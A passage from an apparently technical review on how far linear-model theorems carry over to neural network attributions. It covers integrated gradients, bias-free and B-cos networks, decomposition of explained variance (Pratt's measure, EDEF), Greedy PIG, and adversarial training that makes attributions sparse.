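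Myana and colleagues note that many recent networks use smooth units instead, such as GELU in the vision transformer ViT-Base and SiLU in EfficientNet, and that these meet the assumption. But they add that nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constants of a deep network in practice, so they use L only in their analysis. Knowing only that L is finite doesn't help much when L needs to be small.

There is some reason to think that a network's coefficients usually aren't stable under small changes to the input, even when its predictions are. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, study attacks that change an image imperceptibly and leave the predicted class the same, but greatly change the attribution. They show that a Lipschitz gradient would prevent this and consider typical networks unlikely to have one.

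A standard fix is to replace the network with a smoothed version, which averages the original's output over Gaussian noise added to the input. Wang and colleagues prove that the smoothed network's gradient has L ≤ 2F/σ², where F is the largest absolute output and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The bound also holds for ReLU networks.

For a probability, F is 1, and with pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, L can be as large as 200. Two colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels whose values typically differ by 0.1 are about 39 apart, so the stability bound lets their coefficient vectors differ by 3,900. But the smoothed network's gradient can't be longer than about 8, so no two of its coefficient vectors can differ by more than about 16. The guarantee is therefore informative only for nearly identical images, and it applies to the smoothed network, not to the one in use. Real values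 of L may be much lower than this worst case, but someone would have to measure them.

Training can also bring a network closer to satisfying the third premise. Wang and colleagues penalize an approximation of the training loss's largest curvature with respect to the input. In their image experiments, this made attributions harder to manipulate, with little loss of accuracy. For someone who wants to transfer a linear result, this kind of training may be more promising than hoping the premise already holds.

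### Linear and additive models

For some classes of model, w(x) has enough structure to make the third premise easy to check. The simplest is the linear model itself, where the choice of attribution method hardly matters. Ancona and colleagues compare IG with gradient times input, occlusion (setting one feature to zero and recording the drop in output), layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. The last two pass credit backwards through the network and replace the derivative at each nonlinear unit with a ratio. LRP uses output over input, and DeepLIFT uses change in output over change in input. A linear model has no nonlinear units, so these ratios are all 1, and with a zero baseline all five methods give wᵢxᵢ.

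The methods often disagree on deep networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Ancona and colleagues' shallow film-review network is an exception, and all five methods agreed almost perfectly on it. The methods did not agree on a recurrent network with multiplicative gates that did the same task, although both networks were 87.3% accurate on the test set. A near-linear network can therefore perform well, at least on a task where individual words carry most of the information.

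Additive models are the next step up. Their output is a constant plus a separate function of each feature:

f(x) = b + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

The derivative with respect to xᵢ depends only on xᵢ, so every path gives feature i the same contribution, hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ), as does the Shapley value. Attributions are not unique in general, but here, for a fixed baseline, only methods that don't follow a path can give different ones. The coefficient wᵢ(x) is the slope of the line joining the points on the graph of hᵢ at x′ᵢ and xᵢ. For x₁² + x₂² at (2, 3), with a zero baseline, the contributions are 4 and 9 and the coefficients are 2 and 3. Raising x₁ to 4 changes its own coefficient to 4 but doesn't change the coefficient of x₂, as it did for the product.

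Ancona and colleagues' theorem also needs correcting for additive models. They concluded that contributions match the effect of removing features, for every group of features, only if the model behaves linearly. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, but additive models have no such pair. With IG and occlusion, contributions for x₁² + x₂² match for every group. Those for ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) match with all five methods, although the function isn't linear over positive and negative inputs. A match for every group is therefore evidence that features don't interact, but not that their coefficients are constant.

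A theorem about linear models should transfer to additive models if its proof only requires each feature's effect to be independent of the other features, but it will not if the proof requires that effect to be proportional to the feature's value.

### Networks without biases

In an ordinary network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, called a bias, to each result. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) removes the biases. In a bias-free ReLU network, doubling the input doubles the output of the first layer, and therefore of every later layer. More generally, such a network f satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) for any α ≥ 0.

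It follows that the gradient is the same at every point between the zero input and x. Averaging it changes nothing, and IG with a zero baseline is just the input times the gradient at the input:

w(x) = ∇f(x), and so f(x) = ∇f(x) · x

One vector then gives both the local rates of change and the multipliers that produce the contributions, as in linear regression but usually not in networks. The scores also rise in exact proportion to the image's brightness, so they cannot level off as the image brightens, as Inception's did.

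Hesse and colleagues prove more generally that if f(αx) = αᵏf(x), the IG coefficients from a zero baseline are the gradient divided by k. The product x₁x₂ has k = 2, which is why its coefficients are half its gradient.

They trained three well-known image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. They then measured top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the five highest-scoring ones) and how much gradient times input differed from integrated gradients (IG).

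| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference from IG with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain in the last column come from approximating IG's integral numerically.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that IG and similar methods behave like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently smooth model, any attribution method that meets certain axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero if the model is linear, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small for networks used in practice, and it was evidently large in the networks with biases.

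Removing biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues don't guarantee that the loss will be this small for every architecture, and they recommend testing it first. The method also requires the output to be zero when the input is zero. It fixes the baseline at zero, so features with values close to zero get little attribution even if they matter.

### Exact linear maps that are not IG

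A ReLU network with biases computes W(x)x + b(x), where the matrix W(x) and the vector b(x) depend on which units are active. Gradient times input leaves out b(x). IG accounts for the full change in output from the baseline, but only because it averages gradients along the path from the baseline to x. Some researchers have instead looked for a matrix that gives the exact output when multiplied by x, without a bias term or a path.

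Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, build such a matrix into the network. An ordinary unit computes the product w · x. A B-cos unit first scales its weight vector to length 1 and then computes

(w · x) × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a constant, such as 2. The second factor is a number that depends on the input, so each layer amounts to an input-dependent matrix times its input. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives f(x) = W(x)x. The networks have no biases, and the best of them classify more than 80% of ImageNet images correctly.

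This matrix is exact, but it isn't the path-averaged gradient. Take one unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The input has length 5, so its cosine with the weights is 3/5 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

| Decomposition | Coefficients | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos matrix | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 and 0 |
| IG, zero baseline | (0.984, −0.288) | 2.952 and −1.152 |

Both pairs of contributions add up to 1.8. The B-cos matrix assigns x₂ a contribution of zero because x₂ has zero weight. IG assigns it a negative contribution because raising x₂ turns the input away from the weight vector, which lowers the output. A theorem about one set of coefficients needn't hold for the other, so anyone who transfers a result has to say which set they mean.

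The B-cos design also changes how the weights relate to the data. In a toy classification problem, Böhle and colleagues kept the points of one class fixed and changed those of the other classes. An ordinary linear classifier's best weights for the fixed class changed a lot, but a B-cos unit's best weights stayed the same when B was high enough. A result about how a linear classifier's weights for one class depend on the points of other classes would be false for these units, even though the network has an exact linear form at every input.

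Something similar is possible for large language models without retraining, as Golden (2025) shows in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Much of the nonlinearity in these models comes from multiplying or dividing one quantity by another. Attention weights multiply values, gates multiply signals, and normalisation layers divide by a measure of size. In each case, Golden fixes one factor at its value for the current input and differentiates only with respect to the other. This gives a modified Jacobian (a matrix of derivatives) for each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. Multiplying each matrix by its embedding and adding the results reproduces the model's output.

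The reconstruction error was about one millionth of the output's standard deviation with 32-bit arithmetic and about one thousandth with 16-bit. Golden demonstrates the method on six families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The largest model has 70 billion parameters.

The precision follows from the construction. At (2, 3), the same method applied to x₁x₂ treats x₂ as the constant 3 and returns the coefficients (3, 0), which reproduce the output of 6 exactly. Treating x₁ as the constant instead returns (0, 2), which is just as exact. IG's coefficients are (1.5, 1). The modified Jacobian leaves out an input's effect on gates and attention weights, so it measures something different from IG.

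Despite the paper's title, the map isn't valid in the neighbourhood of the input. Golden writes that the matrices will be extremely different a short distance away. In a pilot test, he took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixed its output into the processing of unrelated sentences. Qwen 3 then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix evidently contains some information about its original phrase, which may be useful for steering a model, but it doesn't describe how the model handles other sentences.

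### Exact at every input, but not one linear model

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is about as well behaved as a nonlinear network can be. It has no biases, so its gradient and its path-averaged gradient agree, and it is a one-layer model, so its coefficients are always a multiple of the same weights. With a zero baseline:

| Input | Output | Coefficients | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) | 2 and −1 |
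| (1, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 |

Each row is an exact linear decomposition, but the first row's coefficients predict −1 at (1, 2), where the output is 0, and the second row's predict 0 at (2, 1), where the output is 1. A linear model with coefficients (⅔, −⅓) matches both outputs, but it gives ½ at the midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), where the network gives 0. Any other linear model that matches both outputs would also give ½ there.

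Even a very small error at each input is therefore no evidence that one set of coefficients works for several inputs. To apply a theorem about a single w, a researcher has to compare w(x) across inputs or test the coefficients from one input on another.

Another approach is to accept that the coefficients vary and look for patterns in the variation. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply IG to the hidden units of ResNet-50 instead of the input pixels. For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, they calculate how much each channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern at different positions) contributes to the highest class score. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each image's list of contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns, which they call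 modes. On average across layers, the modes accounted for 85% of the variance in the contributions.

The modes were also useful for intervening in the network. Removing the 2% of channels most prominent in the two modes most closely associated with "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on other classes. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, choosing channels by contribution worked better than choosing by activation.

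Melander and colleagues report empirical results and don't transfer any theorem about linear models. The 85% also doesn't show that the network switches among a few linear models. The autoencoder had three times as many modes as channels, and a similar autoencoder accounted for 84% of the variance in the activations alone. A contribution is a coefficient times a change in activation, so recurring patterns in contributions could come largely from recurring activations. Testing whether the coefficients themselves recur would require running the same analysis on the path-averaged gradients.

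### Linear in the parameters or linear in the inputs

Some theory describes certain deep networks as linear models in a different sense. If a network is very wide and its initial weights have a suitable scale, training barely moves each parameter from its starting value θ₀. A first-order approximation then describes the trained network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇_θ f(x; θ₀)

This is the setting of the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their parameter gradients, ∇_θ f. The approximation is linear in the parameters θ, and its features are the entries of ∇_θ f(x; θ₀). Theorems about least squares, including the normal equations and results about gradient descent, therefore apply directly. But the approximation is still nonlinear in x, and IG attributes the output to x.

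Polynomial regression is a small example of the same structure. The model f(x) = c₁x + c₂x² is linear in c₁ and c₂, so ordinary regression theory applies to both coefficients. With a zero baseline, IG gives x the coefficient c₁ + c₂x. If c₁ = 2 and c₂ = −1, this is zero at x = 2, although neither regression coefficient is zero. A theorem about when c₁ or c₂ vanishes therefore doesn't establish when the IG coefficient does. A researcher who cites the neural tangent kernel to justify applying a linear-model theorem to a network still needs a separate argument connecting results about the parameters to w(x).

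The opposite case is a network that is linear in its inputs but not in its parameters. Stacking layers without nonlinear units produces one, and the smallest example is f(x) = abx, with two parameters and one feature. IG gives the coefficient ab for every input and baseline, so every theorem about a fixed linear function applies exactly, but theorems about training may not. Gradient descent on an ordinary regression can learn from a starting coefficient of zero. If a and b both start at zero, however, neither ever changes, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each is proportional to the other. From any other starting point, with very small steps, the product ab changes a² + b² times as fast as the regression coefficient would.

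## Can regression's breakdown of explained variance be extended to networks?

A regression's R² is the fraction of the target's variance that the model explains. Statisticians have several formulas for dividing R² among the features, and IG reproduces one of them exactly when applied to the model's squared error instead of its prediction. The attributions then measure how much each feature improves accuracy. This result concerns least-squares regression, not logistic regression.

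### Attributing the reduction in error

Subtracting the mean from every feature and from the target makes the feature means an all-zero baseline and removes the model's constant. For one example, let y be the target, ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ the prediction and r = y − ŷ the residual.

1. At position t on the line from the means to the observed values, a linear model predicts tŷ, so the squared error is (y − tŷ)².
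2. The derivative of this error with respect to feature j is −2wⱼ(y − tŷ). Applied to the reduction in error, IG therefore gives feature j the amount wⱼxⱼ × ∫₀¹ 2(y − tŷ) dt, which is wⱼxⱼ(2y − ŷ).
3. Since 2y − ŷ = y + r, averaging over the examples gives Cⱼ = wⱼCov(xⱼ, y) + wⱼCov(xⱼ, r).
4. By the normal equations, the residuals are uncorrelated with every feature. The second term is zero, and Cⱼ = wⱼCov(xⱼ, y).

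Only step 4 uses the normal equations, so the first three steps hold for any linear model, however its weights were chosen. By completeness, the Cⱼ always sum to Var(y) − Var(r). For least squares, Cⱼ is the coefficient of feature j times the feature's covariance with the target. Dividing Cⱼ by Var(y) gives the feature's share of R².

A 1973 regression textbook by Kerlinger and Pedhazur already gives this breakdown of R². It is usually called Pratt's measure, after John Pratt, who justified it with a symmetry argument in *Dividing the Indivisible* (1987).

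Take two features and a target, all with variance 1. The features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 with the target. The normal equations are

w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.6 and 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.2

and their solution is w₁ = 0.667 and w₂ = −0.133. The shares are 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.400 and −0.133 × 0.2 = −0.027, which sum to an R² of 0.373.

### What a negative share means

The second feature's share is negative, but the model explains more variance with it than without it. Replacing the feature with its mean lowers R² from 0.373 to 0.356, and refitting the regression without it lowers R² to 0.360. The table compares Pratt's measure with four other ways of dividing the same R². "Switching on" a feature means moving it from its mean to its observed values while the coefficients stay fixed.

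| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IG on the error (Pratt's measure) | 0.400 | −0.027 |
| Switch on feature 1, then feature 2 | 0.356 | 0.018 |
| Switch on feature 2, then feature 1 | 0.444 | −0.071 |
| Fit feature 1 alone, then refit with both | 0.360 | 0.013 |
| Fit feature 2 alone, then refit with both | 0.040 | 0.333 |

Feature 2 has a negative coefficient because it corrects for something in feature 1. Since feature 2 is positively correlated with the target, this correction pushes predictions the wrong way on its own and helps only when feature 1 is also switched on. IG moves both features together, which gives the same result as averaging over the two orders of switching them on. This is also the Shapley value for the fixed model. Averaging over the two orders but refitting the model at each step instead gives feature 2 a share of +0.027. The sign of feature 2's share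 therefore depends on whether we keep this model fixed or use the best model for each set of features.

In least squares, a feature's share is negative exactly when its coefficient and its covariance with the target have opposite signs, and it is zero if the covariance is zero. A suppressor variable, which improves the prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature, therefore has a share of zero, although its attribution in the prediction is nonzero.

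Negative shares become more common as features become more correlated. In *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, Hentschel (2026) simulated linear data with five features and an R² of 0.30. The proportion of negative shares rose from 3% with uncorrelated features to 20% when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. In the correlated case, the negative shares added up to about a fifth of the explained variance.

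### The same integral for a network

For a network f, let x(t) be the point at position t on the line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The share of feature j is the average over examples of

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ 2(y − f(x(t))) × ∂f/∂xⱼ(x(t)) dt

These shares still sum to the reduction in mean squared error from the baseline to the actual inputs, because completeness applies to any function, including the loss. This total equals the explained variance only if the network predicts the mean of the target at the feature means, as a least-squares regression does. If the network's output there differs from that mean by δ, the shares sum to the explained variance plus δ².

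The extension can assign explained variance to features that get none under the regression formula. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature covaries with the target, so a linear regression explains none of the variance and both of Pratt's shares are zero. A network that computes x₁x₂ explains all of it, and the integral assigns half to each feature.

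However, the individual shares no longer reduce to a coefficient times a covariance. Step 4 can fail because a network needn't satisfy the normal equations for its input features, but the formula can fail even when the residuals are zero. Let x₁ and x₂ again be +1 or −1, but equal to each other in 75% of examples, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Let the target be x₁ + x₂, which has a variance of 3.

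| Model | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ + x₂³ | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Both models predict every example perfectly, because the cube of +1 or −1 is the number itself. Ordinary IG also gives them the same attributions for every prediction. The models' outputs differ only between the baseline and the data. Halfway along the line, x₁ has made half its contribution but x₂³ only an eighth. By the time x₂ has much effect, x₁ has already removed part of the error that either feature could have removed, so that part is attributed to x₁. The proof fails at step 1, which assumes that the prediction grows in proportion to t.

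The regression formula does hold exactly for a network's last layer if that layer computes a constant plus a weighted sum of hidden activations, v₁h₁ + … + vₘhₘ, and unpenalised training on squared error has reached a stationary point. The derivative of the output with respect to vₖ is hₖ, so the layer then satisfies the normal equations with hidden units in place of input features. The share of unit k is vₖCov(hₖ, y), and the shares sum to the explained variance on the training data. Hentschel also allows credit to be assigned to internal activations. Finding out which input features matter still requires tracing the hidden units back to the inputs, which again involves the path integral.

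### Hentschel's decomposition of explained fit

Hentschel derives the shares for linear models by another route and calls the method EDEF, for Euler Decomposition of Explained Fit. He writes the reduction in mean squared error as 2Cov(y, ŷ) − Var(ŷ). Doubling the predictions doubles the first term and quadruples the second. By Euler's theorem, which also underlies the result for networks without biases, each term is the sum of its inputs times their partial derivatives, divided by 1 for the first term and by 2 for the second. With ŷⱼ = wⱼxⱼ as the inputs, this gives

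Cⱼ = 2Cov(y, ŷⱼ) − Cov(ŷ, ŷⱼ)

This equals the expression in step 3, so it holds for penalised regressions and for new data. Hentschel presents it as the exact solution for dividing a model's accuracy among its features, but every row of the first table is also exact. He justifies the straight line by arguing that other paths introduce an ordering of the features that the fitted model doesn't contain.

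Hentschel also shows that several methods coincide for least squares on its own training data. For example, multiplying each IG attribution of a prediction by the prediction itself, and then averaging over the examples, gives Pratt's measure again. The agreement depends on the normal equations. In the two-feature example, doubling both coefficients is enough to destroy it:

| Average over the examples | Total, least squares | Total, coefficients doubled |
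|---|---|---|
| IG on the reduction in error | 0.373 | 0 |
| IG attribution × target | 0.373 | 0.747 |
| IG attribution × prediction | 0.373 | 1.493 |

The doubled model is no more accurate than always predicting the mean, and only the first row shows this. Averaging a network's ordinary attributions to find out which features make it accurate can lead to the same problem.

For classifiers, Hentschel uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In logistic regression, the score before the S-shaped function is a sum of components, and he moves it in a straight line from its baseline value to its fitted value. Suppose the correct class is the positive one and the score rises from 0 to 3. The residual, 1 minus the predicted probability, falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and averages 0.215 along the line. If two features contribute 2 and 1 to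 the score, multiplying these by the average residual gives shares of 0.43 and 0.21. The shares add up to 0.64, which is the fall in log loss from 0.69 to 0.05. They don't simplify to Pratt's formula, because unpenalised logistic regression's version of the normal equations constrains the residuals only at the end of the line, where the scores reach their fitted values.

In simulations with 500 observations for fitting and 500 for evaluation, EDEF matched Pratt's measure exactly on the fitting data. On the new data, the largest gap between the two methods' percentage shares was typically 1.5 points when R² was 0.60, but 59 points when it was 0.02. The column for average R² on new data looks wrong, because every value is within 0.001 of the true one, even when the true R² is only 0.02. Estimating five coefficients from 500 observations should reduce that 0.02 to about 0.01, so Hentschel may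 have calculated this column with the true coefficients instead of the fitted ones.

Each share is an average over examples, so it has an ordinary standard error. In the simulations, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The same calculation works for a fixed network because the path integral gives one number per example before averaging.

Hentschel then fitted a ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the coefficients, to half of 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa. On the other half, EDEF's shares had a correlation of 0.99 with those from SAGE, which estimates Shapley values for a model's accuracy by sampling. This agreement is mainly a check on the software, since the two quantities are mathematically equal for a linear model with squared error. EDEF took about 0.003 seconds, and SAGE took 280 seconds. EDEF's correlation with SHAP, which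 summarises Shapley attributions of the predictions, was 0.78.

SHAP gave more credit than EDEF to a house's overall condition. Hentschel attributes this to redundancy, because condition is correlated with quality, age and size. But under the formula, a redundant feature with a sizeable coefficient and a clear correlation with price would still get a sizeable share. Condition has a large effect on predictions but a small share, which suggests that it has little covariance with price. That is closer to suppression than to redundancy.

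None of these tests uses a neural network. Hentschel leaves that case to a companion working paper, which uses numerical integration to attribute a network's accuracy to its inputs. The software's PyPI page, *Euler Decomposition of Explained Fit*, gives the general rule that, for one observation, the contributions sum to the loss at the baseline input minus the loss at the observed input. Hentschel put the paper on his website in May 2026. It lists no journal or conference, so it has probably not been peer reviewed.

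### Greedy PIG

Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the same regression formula in *Greedy PIG* while looking for ways to select features. (PIG stands for path integrated gradients, their name for IG.) They wanted a small set of features that preserves a model's output or accuracy when every other feature stays at its baseline.

Their Lemma A.1 covers least squares. In the notation used here, X is the table of features, y now stands for the whole column of targets, and sⱼ runs from 0 to 1 as feature j switches on. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The function to be attributed is the negative squared error,

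g(s) = −‖X(w ⊙ s) − y‖²

1. Its gradient is ∇g(s) = 2w ⊙ Xᵀ(y − X(w ⊙ s)).
2. When every sⱼ equals t, this becomes 2w ⊙ (Xᵀy − tXᵀXw).
3. The normal equations, XᵀXw = Xᵀy, reduce it to 2(1 − t) w ⊙ Xᵀy.
4. The integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1, so the IG scores are w ⊙ Xᵀy, or ½∇g(0).

For centred data, dividing by the number of examples gives Pratt's measure, a connection the paper doesn't make. The printed lemma gives the scores as w ⊙ ∇g(0), which has an extra factor of 2w. In the two-feature example, that formula gives 0.533 and 0.007, which sum to 0.540 instead of 0.373. It also makes the second score positive, although the paper warns that IG can produce negative scores in linear regression. The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, which never uses the lemma.

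Axiotis and colleagues say such scores come from correlations between features. They prove that a feature's IG score differs from the effect of switching it on alone by at most half the largest total interaction between one feature and the others. In the example, IG gives the features 0.400 and −0.027, and switching on each one alone gives 0.356 and −0.071. Both gaps are 0.044, which equals the bound. "Correlation" here means an interaction in g. In a regression's squared error, interactions come from correlated features, but in a network's output for a single image they come from the network.

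Greedy PIG runs IG, selects the highest-scoring features, fixes them at their observed values, and runs IG again on the rest. In the example, it selects feature 1 with a score of 0.400. Feature 2 then scores 0.018, because it can correct feature 1, which is already fixed at its observed value. This removes the negative score, but the two scores now sum to 0.418, so completeness no longer holds. Greedy PIG therefore selects features but doesn't divide up the explained variance.

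Running IG again sometimes helps with duplicate features too. If either of two copies is enough for the model, the second scores zero once the first is selected. But a regression may split its weight between the copies. Suppose feature 1 appears twice in the example, each time with a coefficient of 0.333. After Greedy PIG selects one copy, the other's score falls from 0.200 to 0.089, which is still well above feature 2's. Keeping both copies is correct for a fixed model, because its usual prediction depends on both, but it wastes a place among the selected features if someone plans to retrain on them.

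On 1,466 ImageNet photographs, Axiotis and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pixel values, replaced the rest with grey, and recorded how the probability of the originally predicted class changed as they kept more values. With the MobileNetV2 network, the area under the resulting curve was 0.85 for Greedy PIG and 0.26 for IG. However, Greedy PIG selects values by maximising this same probability. A more independent test used only 25 grids of four photographs and checked whether the highest scores for a class fell on the photograph of that class. Greedy PIG passed in 83% of cases and IG in 66%.

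The test closest to regression used a network with three hidden layers to predict clicks in data from the advertising company Criteo. Axiotis and colleagues selected features with each method and trained new networks on them. With ten features, the validation loss was 0.4641 for IG and 0.4627 for Greedy PIG; with thirty, it was 0.4533 and 0.4509. They did not report how much the loss varied between training runs, so it is hard to tell whether such small differences are reliable.

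A version of Greedy PIG that needs less computation replaces the integral in each round with a single gradient at the current baseline. Its losses were 0.4629 and 0.4508, practically the same as with the integral. For least squares, the corrected lemma explains why this shortcut can work, at least in the first round. The gradient at the baseline is exactly twice the integral, so both rank the features identically. The lemma doesn't cover the Criteo network, which isn't linear, but the shortcut worked there too.

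## Does training that makes linear models sparse make network attributions sparse?

L1 regularization adds the lasso's penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, to the training loss of any model. The lasso's coefficients become sparse during training, so testing whether network attributions also become sparse requires training networks with the penalty.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares L1 regularization with adversarial training, both of which make one-layer models sparse. In deep networks, adversarial training still made integrated gradients attributions sparser, but L1 regularization had much less effect. The paper's theory covers logistic regression and similar classifiers, not least-squares regression.

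### Adversarial training in a one-layer model

Imperceptible changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training defends against this by training the model on examples that have each been altered to increase the loss as much as possible. In the version relevant here, the alteration can change each feature by at most ε.

For a one-layer classifier, the worst alteration has a simple formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the loss be g(−y w·x), where g is convex and never decreases. Logistic regression fits this description, with g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The loss rises as y w·x falls, so the worst alteration moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers y w·x. The total fall is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the adversarial loss is

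g(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x)

The lasso's penalty contains the same sum, but there it is added to the loss, and here it is inside the loss function.

Chalasani and colleagues calculate how one step of gradient descent on this loss changes the weight of a weak feature. They first shift each feature so that zero lies midway between its averages in the two classes. The strength of feature i, aᵢ, is then the average of y xᵢ, which is half the gap between the two class averages. If ε is larger than |aᵢ|, an adversary can move the two classes towards each other far enough to reverse the order of their averages.

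1. With a learning rate of 1, a step changes wᵢ by g′ × (y xᵢ − ε sgn(wᵢ)), where g′ is the slope of g at the current example and sgn(wᵢ) is the sign of the weight.
2. If g′ were unrelated to feature i, the average change would be ḡ′ × (aᵢ − ε sgn(wᵢ)), where ḡ′ is the average slope.
3. In fact, g′ is larger on examples that the model gets wrong, because g is convex. These tend to be the examples on which feature i points to the wrong label, so they pull the weight towards zero.

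The result is an upper bound:

expected change in |wᵢ| ≤ ḡ′ × (aᵢ sgn(wᵢ) − ε)

If the feature is weaker than ε, the right-hand side is negative and the weight shrinks on average. In ordinary training ε is 0, so the bound allows a weak feature's weight to keep growing as long as it has the correct sign.

Suppose two features have strengths of 0.5 and 0.05, and ε is 0.1. If both weights start at zero, the first step is the same as in ordinary training, and each weight grows in proportion to its feature's strength. After that, the average change in the second weight is at most ḡ′ × (0.05 − 0.1), so training pushes that weight back towards zero.

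The bound requires feature i to be independent of the other features given the label. The full theorem requires only that a group of features be independent of the rest given the label, but it then describes just a weighted average over the group. A group containing every feature always qualifies, so the theorem always applies to the whole model, but then it doesn't show which weights shrink. The version for more than two classes handles only single features and needs further assumptions about the data.

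### From one step to the final weights

The theorem covers a single training step. Chalasani and colleagues considered the weights at the end of training too difficult to analyse directly, but for logistic regression the bound does constrain them. At a minimum of the adversarial loss, the expected change in every nonzero weight is zero. If a feature satisfies the independence condition and is weaker than ε, the expected change in its weight is negative whenever that weight is nonzero. Its weight at any minimum must therefore be exactly zero, as in the lasso.

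Adversarial training removes such a feature if |aᵢ| < ε, whereas L1 regularization removes it if ḡ′|aᵢ| < λ. Because ḡ′ falls as the model fits better, the L1 cutoff depends on the remaining error, while the adversarial cutoff is fixed at ε, in the feature's own units.

If features aren't independent, one with zero strength can keep a large weight. Let n be +2 or −2 at random, and let the features be x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n. The second feature has the same average in both classes, so its strength is 0. But x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, and an adversary with ε = 0.1 can change this difference by at most 0.2, so weights of (1, −1) classify every altered example correctly. With x₁ alone, the best cutoff misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered examples. Adversarial training therefore keeps x₂, which is a suppressor variable. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related even within a class,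 so the single-feature result wouldn't apply to pixels even if the classifier had only one layer.

### Sparse weights and sparse attributions

Zero weights give zero attributions in a one-layer model. Its path-averaged gradient is always a multiple of w, and completeness fixes the multiple. The result is a formula with no integral:

IGᵢ(x) = [f(x) − f(x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / (w · (x − x′))

Each feature's share of the change in output equals its share of the change in the score w·x. In a logistic model with weights (2, 0, −1), input (1, 1, 1) and a zero baseline, the score rises from 0 to 1, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The features contribute 0.462, 0 and −0.231, which add up to the 0.231 rise in probability.

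The formula divides by zero if the score doesn't change, but IG is still well defined. At (1, 1, 2), for example, the score is 0 along the whole line from the baseline. The S-shaped function has a slope of 0.25 at 0, so the contributions are 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

Chalasani and colleagues measure sparseness with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. They apply it to the absolute values of the attributions. With v₍₁₎ as the smallest of d values and v₍d₎ as the largest,

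G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (v₍ₖ₎ / total) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

The index is 0 if all features have equal attributions. If m of the d features have equal attributions and the rest have none, it is 1 − m/d. A gain of 0.06 is therefore comparable to cutting the proportion of features in use by 6 percentage points. The contributions 0.462, 0 and −0.231 give an index of 0.44, out of a maximum of 0.67 for three features.

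Multiplying every attribution by the same number doesn't change the index. In a one-layer model, the index therefore depends only on the products wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the attributions of the probability are exactly as sparse as those of the score.

### Stable explanations

Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for the same one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable explanations. The penalty uses IG to attribute the change in loss between a training example x and a nearby point z, and takes the largest possible sum of absolute attributions:

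loss at x + max over z of Σᵢ |IGᵢ| = adversarial loss at x

where each feature of z is within ε of the same feature of x.

Completeness explains most of this. At the worst nearby point, every feature has moved in the direction that increases the loss, so no attribution is negative and the absolute values add up to the increase in loss. Convexity ensures that no other nearby point gives a larger sum. For the logistic model above, with y = +1 and ε = 0.1, the worst point lowers the first feature to 0.9 and raises the third to 1.1. The loss rises from 0.313 to 0.403, and IG attributes 0.060 of the increase to the first feature and 0.030 to the third.

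One half of the equivalence holds for any network that satisfies completeness. The absolute attributions sum to at least the change in loss, so the loss with the stability penalty is at least as large as the adversarial loss. In a deep network it can be much larger, because large positive and negative attributions can cancel.

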